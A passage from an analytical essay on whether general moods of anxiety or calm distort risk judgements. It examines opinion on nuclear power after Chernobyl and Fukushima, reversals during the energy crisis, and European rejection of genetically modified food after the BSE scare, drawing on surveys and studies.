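Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated that experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics, including gun control and taxation. Participants read a table comparing cities with and without a policy and said whether the policy had made things better or worse. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. But people who were better with numbers were more likely to answer correctly whether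 or not the answer suited their politics.

This weakens, at least for this task, Kahan's claim that people who reason well use that skill to defend their side. It doesn't fully support Sunstein either, because numerical skill did not reduce the political bias.

Kahan's account suggests that researchers should estimate the change in worry separately for each group before they attribute it to a general mood. Such a mood should make most groups more worried, while an event that people interpret through their values may alarm some groups and reassure others. In the comparison method, an average rise of 4 points could combine a rise of 10 in one half of the population with a fall of 2 in the other. But cultural commitments usually change slowly, so they can't by themselves explain why a whole country worries more in one year than the next.

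### Dangers that calm periods hide

A calm or hopeful period can distort judgement too, by making people worry too little. Sunstein notes that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, and that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines steadily as memories fade. The danger doesn't fade with the memories, so at least some of these changes must be mistakes.

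Quiet years justify some reassurance. In the regulator example, one period without a scandal lowers the reasonable estimate for the new food from 0.29% to 0.2%. Shoppers who conclude that the food carries no risk are much more reassured than that drop justifies.

Britain's reaction to asbestos stayed muted for decades, although the danger was real. In 1930 government inspectors reported lung scarring in about a quarter of the asbestos textile workers they had examined. The government introduced dust controls for parts of the industry the next year, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, and manufacturers sold asbestos as protection against fire, so the older and more vivid fear of fire probably made the material seem safer than it was. A hopeful mood alone can't explain the slow response, since those decades included a depression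 and a world war.

Leaded petrol is only a slightly better example of misplaced optimism. The prosperity of the 1920s and the popularity of cars may have made Americans more willing to accept the 1926 committee's reassurance. But companies with an interest in the additive paid for much of the research on its safety over the following decades, which could have led people to underestimate the danger whatever the public mood. The 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues discusses a study of the American opioid crisis that found a similar gap in the framework, which put too little emphasis on economic incentives when explaining why society plays down a risk.

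These cases create a problem for the calm-period standard, because justified alarm will look like distortion if researchers choose a complacent year as their baseline. They should compare an anxious period with several ordinary years, and check what people in those years knew about the danger but ignored. Researchers can then use the standard to identify too little fear as well as too much. Complacency counts as distortion if it would disappear in an ordinary year and people had learned nothing that justified it.

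Safeguards against excessive fear can also block action against a real hazard. Sunstein cites a 1991 ruling as an example of such a legal safeguard. In it, an American court struck down the EPA's ban on most asbestos products because the ban's costs were disproportionate to its benefits. American industry had already given up many uses of asbestos by then, so the court may have been right about the cost of banning some of the rest. But the EPA did not ban the last type of asbestos still being imported until 2024.

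## Nuclear power after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The fire released radioactive material for about nine days, and wind and rain spread it across much of Europe. Opposition to nuclear power rose in every Western country where pollsters asked about it, and the number of working reactors soon began growing much more slowly.

Chernobyl is a hard case for the argument about timing because the technology itself caused the alarm, though it is often treated as a classic case of fear turning people against a technology. Much of the reaction was probably people learning from the accident. Cold War fear of nuclear weapons could count as an existing anxiety, and earlier distrust of governments may also have made the reaction stronger.

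### What one reactor revealed about others

People also became more worried about reactors of other designs, and they were not obviously wrong to. The Chernobyl reactor had serious design flaws, and *Energy Realpolitik* (2008) argues that such a severe accident was "never physically possible" in a Western one. But Hohenemser and Renn's *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (1988) found that the radioactive release was about as large as the worst case the American Physical Society had described in 1975 for a Western water-cooled reactor. In 2011, reactors of an American design melted down at Fukushima in Japan. They released less radioactive material than Chernobyl did, but enough for the accident to get the same top rating on the international severity scale.

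The accident record also gave people a reason to doubt official estimates. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites a yearly chance of core damage of 1 in 20,000 for older American reactors. By 1986 the world's reactors had run for a total of roughly 4,000 years, so at that rate the expected number of such accidents was 0.2. There had been two, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the chance of at least two was only about 2%. This suggests that the true rate was higher, though a flawed Soviet reactor is weak evidence about American ones.

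Many people distinguished between reactor designs. Renn reports in *Public responses to Chernobyl* that about a quarter of Germans thought an accident was as likely in an average German reactor as in one like Chernobyl's. About 70% of Americans believed that a similar accident could happen in the United States, but they may still have thought it very unlikely.

### How far opinion moved

The table shows the share of people who opposed nuclear power. For Britain, it shows the share who opposed building more stations or wanted to close existing ones. The figures come from Renn and from Hohenemser and Renn.

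| Country | Before the accident | Soon after |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 46% (1982) | 69% |
| Britain | 53% | 75% |
| United States | 43% | 49% |
| Yugoslavia | 42% | 78% |

The size of the jump depends partly on the poll. Hohenemser and Renn used a different British survey, which put opposition at 65% before the accident. They report a rise of about 30 percentage points in Finland. The Finnish figures that Makarin and colleagues cite show negative attitudes rising by only 12 points, from 32% to 44%.

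A year after the Chernobyl accident, opposition to nuclear power had fallen in all 11 countries that Hohenemser and Renn compared, but it had not returned to its pre-accident level in any of them. On average, almost half of the increase that followed the accident remained, and in Yugoslavia two-thirds did.

Verplanken (1989), in *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, questioned a sample of Dutch citizens two months before the accident and returned to the same people afterwards. He could therefore see whose opinions changed, which polls of different people can't show. One month after the accident, the respondents were more hostile to nuclear power. Their hostility had eased by six months, as one would expect if the initial fear were fading, but by the end of 1987 it was greater than ever.

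Participants' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe at a Dutch plant jumped after the accident and kept rising until the end of 1987. The later rise is hard to explain as a passing mood. Their views of nuclear power's benefits did not change at first, but slowly became less favourable. If people judged risks and benefits from a single feeling, as the affect heuristic suggests, both judgements should have changed together. The delay suggests that people were gradually reconsidering the case for nuclear power, perhaps because the debate continued.

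A small American survey also suggests that people took account of what had happened. *Chernobyl's Effects on the Perceived Risks of Nuclear Power* (McDaniels, 1988) compared 22 graduate students in Pittsburgh who had rated nuclear power just before the accident with 19 from the same programme who rated it a month later. On a seven-point scale, average dread rose from 5.4 to 5.8, but perceived severity (how certain people were that an accident would be fatal) fell from 5.5 to 4.8. The fall makes sense because few deaths had been confirmed by then. However, the groups were so small that either change could be due to chance.

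### Who changed their minds

Hohenemser and Renn borrowed an explanation from research on Three Mile Island. After an accident, undecided people become opponents and tend to stay opposed. Some supporters waver, then return to their old view if the accident doesn't affect them personally. Existing opponents become more certain.

This would explain why opposition rose so much in Greece and Yugoslavia, where up to 30% of people had no opinion beforehand, and why opinion recovered more in countries such as the United States and Britain, where fewer than 5% were undecided. Hohenemser and Renn thought the data fitted both predictions, but they did not follow individuals to check whose opinions had changed.

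Midden and Verplanken (1990), in *The stability of nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl*, questioned the same 286 Dutch people five times between December 1986 and October 1988. The average attitude was much more stable than individual attitudes. Supporters of nuclear power changed their general view more than opponents did, and were more ambivalent about the risks and benefits. A new scare could therefore probably turn some supporters against nuclear power, while reassurance would have less effect on opponents.

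Temperament seems to have mattered little to views on nuclear power after the accident, at least among people at universities. *Nuclear Attitudes after Chernobyl* (Eiser, Hannover and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 840 people at universities in five countries, carried out within a month of the accident. How respondents usually made decisions had little to do with whether they favoured nuclear power.

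### Fallout and frustration

Hohenemser and Renn found that the change in public opinion after the accident roughly matched the amount of fallout. Opposition rose more in Western countries where people received higher radiation doses, with a correlation of 0.82 just after the accident and 0.79 a year later. Opinion need not have followed the fallout if the accident had mainly released a general dread. Hohenemser and Renn concluded that the public's response had been "surprisingly rational".

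Hohenemser and Renn's graphs give only weak support for that conclusion, because they cover just ten countries and the points are widely scattered. For example, opposition to nuclear power rose by about 30 percentage points in Greece, where the average dose was less than half of Sweden's. Governments also did more to protect people where fallout was heavier, for instance by restricting sales of milk and vegetables. Such measures can frighten people, whatever dose they receive. Hohenemser and Renn acknowledge that government action may have increased opposition.

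The evidence from within countries is also mixed. In Sweden, residents of the Gävle area, which had heavy fallout, were twice as likely to report worry about radiation injury as people in less exposed regions. But preliminary German research described by Renn found that people in the areas with the most fallout took no more precautions than others.

In the same German research, only 15% of Germans were convinced that the fallout would harm their own health, yet more than 70% wanted to ban or at least freeze nuclear energy. Renn's explanation is that contradictory official advice left people angry and confused, and that they directed some of this frustration at nuclear power. The advice was indeed contradictory. Farmers on the German side of Lake Constance kept their cows off the grass, while those on the Swiss side let them graze. Radioactive iodine in milk peaked at about 100 becquerels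 per litre on the German side and about 1,000 on the Swiss side.

If Renn is right, some of the opposition carried over from anger at officials. But a simpler explanation is that someone can think this accident won't hurt them and still not want to risk another one closer to home. Hohenemser and Renn estimated that the fallout might eventually cause up to 28,000 fatal cancers worldwide, or possibly none if very low doses are harmless. Even the highest estimate implied only a tiny risk for most individuals, but a voter could reasonably care about the total.

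Distance later had less effect on how dangerous people thought reactors were. Sjöberg (1996), in *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, reported that Spaniards considered eastern European reactors as dangerous as Swedes did, although Spain is much farther away and had received almost no fallout. The cause could be general anxiety or a lack of information about where the reactors were.

### Fear of the bomb

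In Crease's *Nuclear fear revisited*, the historian Spencer Weart says that much of the fear of reactors is "displaced fear of nuclear war". He thinks this fear began to decline after the American and Soviet leaders met at Reykjavik in October 1986, as the Cold War was ending.

The Dutch movement against nuclear weapons held the two largest demonstrations in the country's history in 1981 and 1983, in response to plans to station American missiles in Europe. *The dynamics of public opinion on nuclear power* (Mulder, 2012) collects 30 Dutch polls from 1973 to 2006. Opposition to new nuclear power stations fell steadily from 1981, and by early 1986 opponents were no longer a majority. If fear of the bomb increased fear of reactors, opposition should have grown in the early 1980s.

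The idea that one worry crowds out another fits these years better than the idea that one worry carries over to another. According to Mulder, the missiles and rising unemployment competed for the attention of people who had campaigned against reactors. But he thinks a government-sponsored debate on energy policy mattered more. It included more than 3,000 local meetings between 1981 and 1984, and may have restored some trust in how the country made decisions. The timing fits, but nobody can tell from a single country which cause was more important.

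Opinion after the Cold War doesn't fit Weart's account well either. Dutch opposition jumped after Chernobyl and hardly declined for almost two decades, although the threat of nuclear war had receded. Weart could reply that people became less afraid of reactors without coming to support new ones. Mulder's polls don't rule this out, since most asked whether the country should build more nuclear power stations, not how much people worried about them. Even so, there would be little evidence that fear of the bomb caused the lasting opposition.

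Distrust may better explain the reaction. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), people came to associate Chernobyl and Fukushima with corruption, secrecy and too few people making the decisions. In France, 63% of people thought their own government was not telling the truth about Chernobyl. Renn says that trust was already low in France and Italy, and that officials' tight control of information may have lowered it further. As with BSE, people had learned this distrust partly from how institutions behaved, and it would not have disappeared in a calmer year.

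### Similar fallout, different policies

Countries with similar fallout later adopted very different policies. The table shows Hohenemser and Renn's figures for the average person's dose over 50 years. Even the highest dose is less than most people receive from natural sources in one year.

| Country | Dose (millisieverts) | Policy after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1.11 | Kept most reactors running past a planned exit in 2010 |
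| West Germany | 0.95 | Kept its reactors, then agreed in 2000 to phase them out |
| Italy | 0.91 | Closed all its reactors by 1990 |
| Finland | 0.83 | Kept its reactors and approved a new one in 2002 |
| Britain | 0.26 | Approved one new reactor in 1987 |
| Netherlands | 0.23 | Halted plans for new reactors |
| France | 0.22 | Went on completing reactors until the end of the 1990s |

Italy is the strongest example of a policy reversal. In November 1987, almost 80% of voters supported repealing three legal provisions that helped the nuclear industry. *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) explains that these provisions let a national committee choose plant sites when local councils had not decided, paid councils that hosted nuclear or coal plants, and allowed the state electricity company to join nuclear projects abroad. Nobody had voted directly on whether to close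 reactors, but the government soon shut one plant and suspended work on another. The remaining plants closed over the next few years.

Italy's nuclear programme was already in trouble, and the paper suggests that politicians may have taken the opportunity to end it. If so, public fear made the decision easier but was not the only reason for it. Germany and Finland had nearly the same average radiation dose as Italy, but their governments did not close their reactors in response.

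France continued its nuclear program despite public distrust, partly because nuclear power supplied about 70% of its electricity. Hohenemser and Renn suspect that French officials took few precautions against the fallout to avoid alarming people about French reactors. If so, the officials acted as an amplification station that weakened the signal about the risk.

Ukraine, where the accident happened, still gets more than half its electricity from nuclear power. The Kennan Institute observes that countries closer to Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory. Familiarity might explain this, or the need for electricity that does not depend on imported fuel such as Russian gas.

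### Decisions that came before

Several countries had turned away from nuclear power before the Chernobyl accident in 1986. In 1978, Austrians voted narrowly against starting up their only nuclear power station, which was already complete. Denmark had also abandoned its plans for nuclear power.

Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, a year after Three Mile Island. According to the Kyiv Post, voters endorsed completing a programme of 12 reactors. Parliament then decided to close them all by 2010. Swedish opinion turned strongly against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but parliament had already planned to phase it out.

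Cost was another problem. *Energy Realpolitik* blames slow and unpredictable licensing for long delays and large cost overruns, and says that cheap oil and gas made nuclear power less competitive. Utilities in the United States ordered no new reactors between 1978 and the 2000s, so that gap began before Chernobyl. *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, in Scientific American, also treats the accident as only one cause of the industry's decline.

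Some regulation came from fear of accidents, so cost and fear are not fully separate explanations. For instance, the stricter American rules that followed Three Mile Island required changes to reactors already under construction, which added to their cost. But the fear behind those rules was about reactors themselves rather than an unrelated anxiety.

### Did Chernobyl stop reactor building?

Makarin and colleagues tried to measure how much Chernobyl slowed the growth of nuclear power, and whether the fossil fuel industry took advantage of it. Their paper is preliminary. They began with the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant, and compared the yearly change in each country's number of working reactors before and after the accident:

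yᵢₜ = β × Postₜ + ΓXᵢₜ + γᵢ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the change in country i in year t. Post is 1 after Chernobyl and 0 before, so β measures how much growth changed. X covers other factors, such as national income, γ accounts for permanent differences between countries, and ε is the remaining error.

| | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest model | −0.30 | −0.70 | 0.01 (not significant) |
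| Allowing for national income | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Allowing for each country's trend | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

In the simplest model, the average democracy added 0.7 fewer reactors per year after Chernobyl than before it. Democracies slowed more than other countries, possibly because their voters and interest groups have more influence.

The main weakness of this comparison is that β captures everything that changed around 1986, including that year's collapse in oil prices, not only Chernobyl. Since the accident happened at the same time for every country, there is no unaffected group to compare with.

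Counting reactors when they start operating makes the problem worse. A reactor usually starts many years after a utility orders it, so a sudden fall in 1986 mostly reflects orders from the 1970s. A count of new orders would show more directly whether the accident changed anyone's plans. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), partly answers this objection by attributing the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies, which could have affected reactors already being built. The slowdown was also greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves.

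Chernobyl may have given interest groups an opportunity to influence nuclear policy. In the United States, Makarin and colleagues compared political donations with votes on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, individual members of Congress were more likely to vote against nuclear power when they had received more money from fossil fuel companies than when they had received less. The change was concentrated in close votes.

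They also estimate that fossil fuel companies' donations rose by about 40% relative to other companies' in the election cycle of the accident. This estimate is fragile because it is significant only at the 10% level and most of the cycle, which covered 1985 and 1986, came before the accident. The increase reflects more companies donating rather than larger donations.

Newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising before the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 published more articles against nuclear power afterwards, although fossil fuel companies did not increase their advertising. Editors may have wanted to please these advertisers, or their readers may already have been more hostile to nuclear power.

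The British evidence is stronger. Miners' unions sponsored some Labour members of Parliament, and nuclear power competed with coal. Before Chernobyl, the sponsored members made about as many speeches against nuclear power as others did. Afterwards they made an extra 0.13 a month each, compared with an average of 0.02 for all members. They did not start talking more about hospitals, clean air or health in general, which suggests that the accident had not simply made them more concerned about safety.

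Most of the increase occurred from 1987 onwards, after the first shock had passed and as a general election approached. A group with an old grievance had found a better argument for it. This does not show that the argument was wrong or that it changed British policy. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, so the researchers could not test whether the argument affected votes.

Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in reactor construction after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution from fossil fuels. This assumes that Chernobyl prevented 389 reactors from being built, more than the 363 that existed in 1985, and that each would have saved about 816,000 years of life. But the 816,000 figure is an estimate for a whole power plant, and many plants have several reactors. They warn against taking the total literally, and they could not estimate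 the harm from accidents that the missing reactors might have had. It is reasonable to conclude that burning more coal killed many people, but not that Chernobyl caused a loss this large.

Nuclear power did not stop growing. GZERO Media (2026) notes that world capacity continued to rise after the accident, only more slowly.

### Fukushima as a second trial

The meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011 are a useful comparison because two explanations for the reaction to Chernobyl no longer applied in Europe. Almost no fallout reached the continent, and the Cold War had been over for two decades.

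Governments reacted differently to the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Germany closed its oldest reactors at once and passed a law to close the rest by the end of 2022. Switzerland's government decided not to replace its reactors at the end of their lives. Italy's government had been planning a return to nuclear power, but about 94% of voters rejected it in a referendum that June. Britain went ahead with plans for new reactors.

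National politics explains this difference better than a general mood of anxiety does, because all four countries were living through the aftermath of the financial crisis and still made opposite decisions. Germany had already agreed on a phase-out in 2000, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident, so the 2011 law mostly restored the earlier timetable. An election in the state of Baden-Württemberg, two weeks after the accident began, also gave German politicians an urgent reason to respond.

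Researchers still disagree about why public opinion changed more in some countries than in others. In *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017) used a survey of more than 23,000 people in 41 countries to examine distance from the accident, press freedom, whether a country had nuclear power and whether it was building more. They concluded that earlier research had misunderstood the role of these national differences.

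Polls taken years apart are weak evidence of how an accident changed public opinion. Makarin and colleagues cite Gallup polls in which American support for nuclear power fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, and attribute the fall to Fukushima. But much else happened in those six years, including a boom in cheap gas from fracking. Surveys from just before and just after the accident would be much better evidence.

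### Fear of shortages

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut its gas exports to Europe, many governments became more favourable to nuclear power. Belgium had planned to close all its reactors by 2025, but decided in 2022 to keep two running for another ten years, and its parliament repealed the phase-out law in May 2025. Sweden removed its limit of ten reactors from January 2024, then agreed to help finance new ones. In 2025 the Italian cabinet approved a bill to allow nuclear power again, despite the referendums of 1987 and 2011.

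Swiss voters backed an energy strategy in 2017 that banned new nuclear plants (Oslobođenje, 2026). On 18 June 2026 the Swiss parliament voted to lift the ban. This was a response to a citizens' initiative called "Electricity for everyone at all times (stop blackouts)", according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026). In October, opponents submitted more than 131,800 signatures to force a referendum, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026), so voters will decide whether to keep the ban.

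The initiative's title suggests that one fear was now competing with another. The group campaigning to lift the ban makes a similar appeal by calling itself the Alliance for Secure Electricity Supply (World Nuclear News, *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors*, 2026).

Renn says that West German confidence in nuclear power had recovered within a year of the earlier accident at Three Mile Island and had even risen above its previous level. He attributes this to the Iranian crisis of 1979, which disrupted oil supplies. France had also launched its large reactor-building programme in response to the oil shock of 1973. But Dutch opposition grew during the 1970s while oil prices were rising, so fear of shortages doesn't always increase support for nuclear power.

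Worrying about electricity shortages can make people see more benefit in nuclear power without distorting their view of its risks, because shortages are a reason to value power stations. To find out whether the energy crisis also made reactors seem safer, researchers would need surveys that asked separately about accidents and supply. Asking only whether people support nuclear power wouldn't show which effect was responsible.

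Keeping an existing reactor open provides electricity the next winter, so the Belgian extension was a direct response to the crisis. A new reactor may take more than a decade to build, so supporting one because of a shortage in 2022 makes sense only if people expect similar shortages in the 2030s or have other reasons to want it.

The reversals also had other causes, and some began long before the energy crisis. Finland approved its new reactor in 2002, and Sweden decided in 2010 to let companies replace old reactors. Mulder found that Dutch opposition was already weakening in the 2000s, as news reports increasingly presented nuclear power as a solution to climate change. The energy crisis probably sped up an existing change rather than suddenly undoing the fear left by Chernobyl.

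Germany is the clearest exception. It had relied heavily on Russian gas and had strong reasons to fear a shortage, but its government postponed the closure of the last three reactors by only a few months. They shut down on 15 April 2023, although polls by then showed that most Germans opposed the closure.

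## Genetically modified food during Europe's food scares

People feared reactors after Chernobyl because one had exploded, but no comparable accident preceded Europeans' rejection of genetically modified food. The earlier scare was about BSE, a cattle disease that spread through feed containing the remains of other cattle and had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Modified food is therefore the closest historical match to the claim about timing, though an imperfect one, because both hazards were in food and the same British ministry was responsible for both.

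### The order of events

Most British consumers did not object to the first genetically modified foods, although campaigners did. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study of press coverage for the UK Parliament, reports that cheese made using modified yeast went on sale in the early 1990s and paste from modified tomatoes in 1995–96. People already knew about BSE, and the epidemic in cattle had peaked in 1993 at more than 1,000 new suspected cases a week, according to *Consumers, Food, Trust and Safety* (Frewer, 2004). Even so, most Britons thought that the benefits of modified food slightly outweighed the risks.

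| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1996 | British ministers link BSE to a fatal human disease |
| Autumn 1996 | American cargoes of mixed modified and ordinary soya reach Europe |
| April 1998 | The British retailer Iceland removes modified ingredients from its own-label food |
| August 1998 | Arpad Pusztai says on television that modified potatoes harmed rats |
| October 1998 | The EU stops approving new modified products |
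| February 1999 | Modified food leads the British news for over a week |
| May–June 1999 | Belgians learn that dioxins have contaminated animal feed |
| June 1999 | Five EU governments say they will block new approvals |
| May 2004 | The EU approves a modified sweetcorn, which ends the halt |

Pusztai, who worked at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, announced his results before other scientists had reviewed them, and the institute suspended him. Modified food had other prominent critics that summer. The Prince of Wales called for a public debate on growing modified crops, the government's wildlife advisers asked for a three-year moratorium, and the House of Commons restaurants stopped serving modified food.

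In the Belgian scare, Frewer says, people were upset less by the danger to health than by their belief that the health ministries were covering it up. The lesson about officials was much the same as in the BSE affair. But the Belgian scare came too late to explain the British press coverage, and neither scare can explain why the halt on approvals began, though they may have helped to prolong it.

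The effects of the BSE announcement and the arrival of modified soya, both in 1996, are harder to separate. Durant and Lindsey think that the announcement made people more sensitive about food in general, but that the soya raised a new issue. Until then, shoppers could choose whether to buy a few clearly labelled products. After the soya arrived, most would soon be eating unlabelled modified ingredients whether they liked it or not.

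The tomato paste provides a rough test of whether fear of beef spread to anything with modified genes. It stayed on sale until 1999, so the same shoppers encountered it during the beef scare, and supermarkets would hardly have kept a product that nobody bought. If the fear had spread, sales of the paste should have fallen in 1996. Its survival suggests that the missing labels mattered more than the public mood, though shoppers may also have considered a cheap tomato paste too trivial to worry about.

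### The press in early 1999

In January 1999 the British government was still promoting biotechnology. One official committee found no evidence that modified crops would endanger wildlife, a House of Lords committee said the benefits of modified food greatly outweighed the risks, and ministers announced £13 million for the industry. Then the Conservative opposition called for a moratorium, which ended a long consensus between the parties. The Daily Mail launched a campaign on 6 February and the Independent on Sunday on 7 February. On 12 February the Guardian published a letter, arranged by an environmental organisation, in which about 20 scientists supported Pusztai.

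Durant and Lindsey counted how often articles on genetically modified food also mentioned BSE or a related term. The share was 25% in January, 15% in early February and 13% over the whole period from January to June. Their conclusion that this "strongly confirms" that BSE helped to set off the debate is too strong, because the count shows only that journalists made the connection. It does not show that they would have written less, or more favourably, without BSE. Even in January, three-quarters of the articles did not mention BSE, and over the whole period organic food came up as often as BSE.

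A BBC radio interview on the morning of 12 February is more telling than the count. The science correspondent was explaining the industry's argument that modified food was not like BSE, because scientists know a lot about what food contains. The presenter, John Humphrys, answered, "Well, they told us that about BSE". An identifiable journalist was treating a new technology more sceptically because of an earlier scare, and the case of the fumigant EDB lacked evidence of this kind. Humphrys didn't have to be afraid to make the point, because he was reasoning from the record of official assurances. The weakness of his argument is that bad assurances about cattle feed are little evidence of whether a particular bean is dangerous.

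Press coverage is also an example of the opportunity route. The Daily Mail and the Daily Express were competing for each other's readers and specialised in popular causes. Before February, about a third of the articles in the campaigning newspapers were commentary, compared with none in the others, and the campaigning papers were usually first to raise new issues. Durant and Lindsey doubt that the editors would have campaigned unless they sensed that readers already agreed. In their account, public opinion had moved away from government policy after 1996, the newspapers noticed, and their coverage then moved opinion further.

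Political reporters wrote about 32% of the news articles, and science and technology reporters only about 10%. Hawkes, a newspaper science editor, called the episode a "media feeding frenzy" of the kind that stops suddenly. Genetically modified food left the front pages after 20 February, but coverage remained well above its 1998 level.

People were more worried by then. In a survey by the research company Mintel, reported by Just Food, the share of British consumers who named modified food as their biggest food concern rose from 36% to 47% in eight months. As with the World Risk Poll, part of the rise could come from people worrying less about something else, such as beef.

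### Attitudes before, during and after the coverage

*The media and genetically modified foods* (2002), by Lynn Frewer, Susan Miles and Roy Marsh, compared British attitudes before, during and after the heavy reporting of spring 1999. Researchers seldom have measurements from before a scare because nobody can predict when one will begin. Perceived risk rose and fell roughly in line with the coverage, while perceived benefit fell and did not recover. Trust in the institutions that regulate food did not change.

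The table compares these results with what two of the three routes would predict.

| | If a passing fear was responsible | If people learned to distrust regulators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Rises, then falls | Rises and stays up | Rose, then fell |
| Perceived benefit | Falls, then recovers | Changes little | Fell and stayed down |
| Trust in regulators | Changes little | Falls | Did not change |

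Neither explanation fits all three results. The rise and fall in perceived risk looks emotional, since regulators can hardly have reformed within months. But the fear, if that is what it was, came from stories about modified food, which makes it integral emotion. Frewer and her co-authors were studying how coverage of modified food affected opinions of it, so the result can't show that anxiety about beef carried over. Memory could also explain the rise and fall, since alarming stories are easier to recall in the month they appear.

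The result for benefits is the hardest to explain through feeling. Under the affect heuristic, perceived benefit should have recovered when perceived risk fell. The study instead describes it as "permanently depressed", although a study of limited length cannot show that the change was permanent. Dutch opinion after Chernobyl was similar in that views of the benefits did not simply follow views of the risk.

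The coverage may plausibly have made people ask for the first time what modified soya was for, and they may have found no answer relevant to them. If so, they learned something about the product rather than the regulator. But a lasting change in opinion doesn't always mean that people have learned something sound, because they can forget an alarming claim and keep the low opinion it gave them.

Trust in regulators may have held steady through the coverage of 1999 because people had already learned to doubt the authorities during the BSE affair. The first measurement came after the BSE crisis broke in March 1996, and a MORI poll in early February 1999 found that most people did not trust ministers to make the right decisions about food safety. Someone who already thinks a regulator is probably unreliable learns little from one more bad report. To test whether BSE lowered trust, and whether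 lower trust made modified food seem riskier, Frewer and her colleagues would have needed to question the same people in 1995.

### What Europeans thought of other technologies

The European Commission surveyed Europeans about biotechnology seven times between 1991 and 2010, and the last survey had 30,800 respondents, according to its report *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010). Researchers calculated an index of optimism from one set of questions, setting the people who expect a technology to improve life against those who expect it to make things worse, which allows technologies to be compared.

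Europeans' optimism about biotechnology fell steeply between 1991 and 1999, while their optimism about computers and solar energy stayed high. If the food scares had made Europeans more anxious in general, optimism about these other technologies should have fallen a little too. By the comparison method set out earlier, the estimated effect of a general anxious mood is therefore close to zero. This estimate is rough because the index measures hopes more than fears, and the spread of the internet could have hidden a small decline in optimism about computers. Britons also worried about mobile phones in those years.

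Jelsøe, Jesuino and colleagues, in *Biotechnology and the European public*, report that by November 1999 Europeans had become more opposed to genetically modified food but still supported medical and environmental uses of genetic engineering. They accepted some risk from modified medicines because they thought the medicines useful. They were roughly neutral about growing modified crops but strongly opposed to the food that comes from them.

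This last difference is some of the better evidence that the food scares mattered. It would appear if anxiety had spread only to other foods, or if the scares had taught people to distrust food regulators. But it would also appear if people in any decade were more squeamish about what they eat than about what grows in a field, and there is no comparable survey from a calm decade to test this.

Some of the opposition predates the announcement about BSE and human disease. A lecture published by BCPC (1999), a British crop-protection body, cites a 1995 survey in which 44% of Europeans considered genetic engineering a serious risk. The Commission's surveys can't show how much of the fall in optimism came before March 1996, because it ran none between 1993 and the autumn of 1996, when both the beef scare and the soya were in the news.

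Later surveys are even harder to explain as a passing mood. Nanowerk reports that optimism about biotechnology had returned to its 1991 level by 2005, though it slipped again by 2010. Support for modified food, however, fell from 1996 to 2010, according to GMWatch's *Eurobarometer*, an account by a group that campaigns against the technology. By 2010 only 5% of Europeans strongly supported such food. In Spain, where farmers were growing modified maize, support fell by 20% in the five years to 2010. The fear of BSE was fading in those years, so something else must have sustained opposition. Rowe and Watermeyer, who reviewed research on public attitudes, warn that too few large studies have tracked opinion over time to support firm conclusions about how it changed.

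### The same beans in America

Americans ate the same soya and had no BSE crisis in 1996. The lecture published by BCPC also reports American surveys by the International Food Information Council, which the food industry funds. About 75% of consumers expected to benefit from biotechnology within five years, and 62% said they were likely to buy a product modified to taste better or fresher. The answers hardly changed between 1997 and 1999, while British opinion was turning against the technology. The questions cast biotechnology in a favourable light, since few modified foods then on sale tasted any better, but a large shift in opinion would still have shown in the answers.

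This is what we would expect if BSE was the cause. But the United States differed from Europe in many other ways:

- **Regulation.** American agencies had decided in the 1980s to judge modified products under existing laws. The European Community passed a separate law for modified organisms in 1990, six years before the beef scare, so Europeans were already treating the technology as a special case.
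- **Farming.** American farmers grew the new crops and profited from them. To most Europeans they were an import.
- **Retail.** A few large chains dominated British grocery shopping and sold much of their food under their own names, so a single decision could clear a whole range of shelves.

*Categories of GM Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Their Antecedents*, a comparison of American and European consumers, found that people who trusted the government and the food industry saw less risk in modified food, while people who trusted activists saw more. Americans were more inclined to trust the government and industry, and Europeans were more inclined to trust activists. Where people lived had only a limited effect of its own. The difference in trust fits the idea that BSE had taught Europeans to doubt officials, but Europeans may have trusted officials less than Americans did long before BSE.

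The amount of press coverage does not seem to explain the contrast. Ten Eyck (2005), in *The media and public opinion on genetics and biotechnology*, analysed 2,000 articles on genetics from the New York Times and the Washington Post. The two papers published 883 articles on the subject in 1992 and 1,921 in 2001, but their slant did not predict Americans' views in a survey in early 2003. Only 55% of respondents trusted the media to tell the truth about biotechnology. Most people the researchers telephoned did not take part, so the survey probably missed those with the least interest. Still, the findings give some reason to doubt that newspapers can create a backlash where readers have no prior complaint.

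In April 1997, about 1.2 million Austrians, more than a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against genetically modified food and crops, although Austria did not find BSE in its cattle until 2001. Austrians had heard about British beef, but their own ministers had not been caught giving false assurances about it. If the BSE scare worked mainly by discrediting a country's regulators, Britain should have turned against modified food first and most strongly, but it did not.

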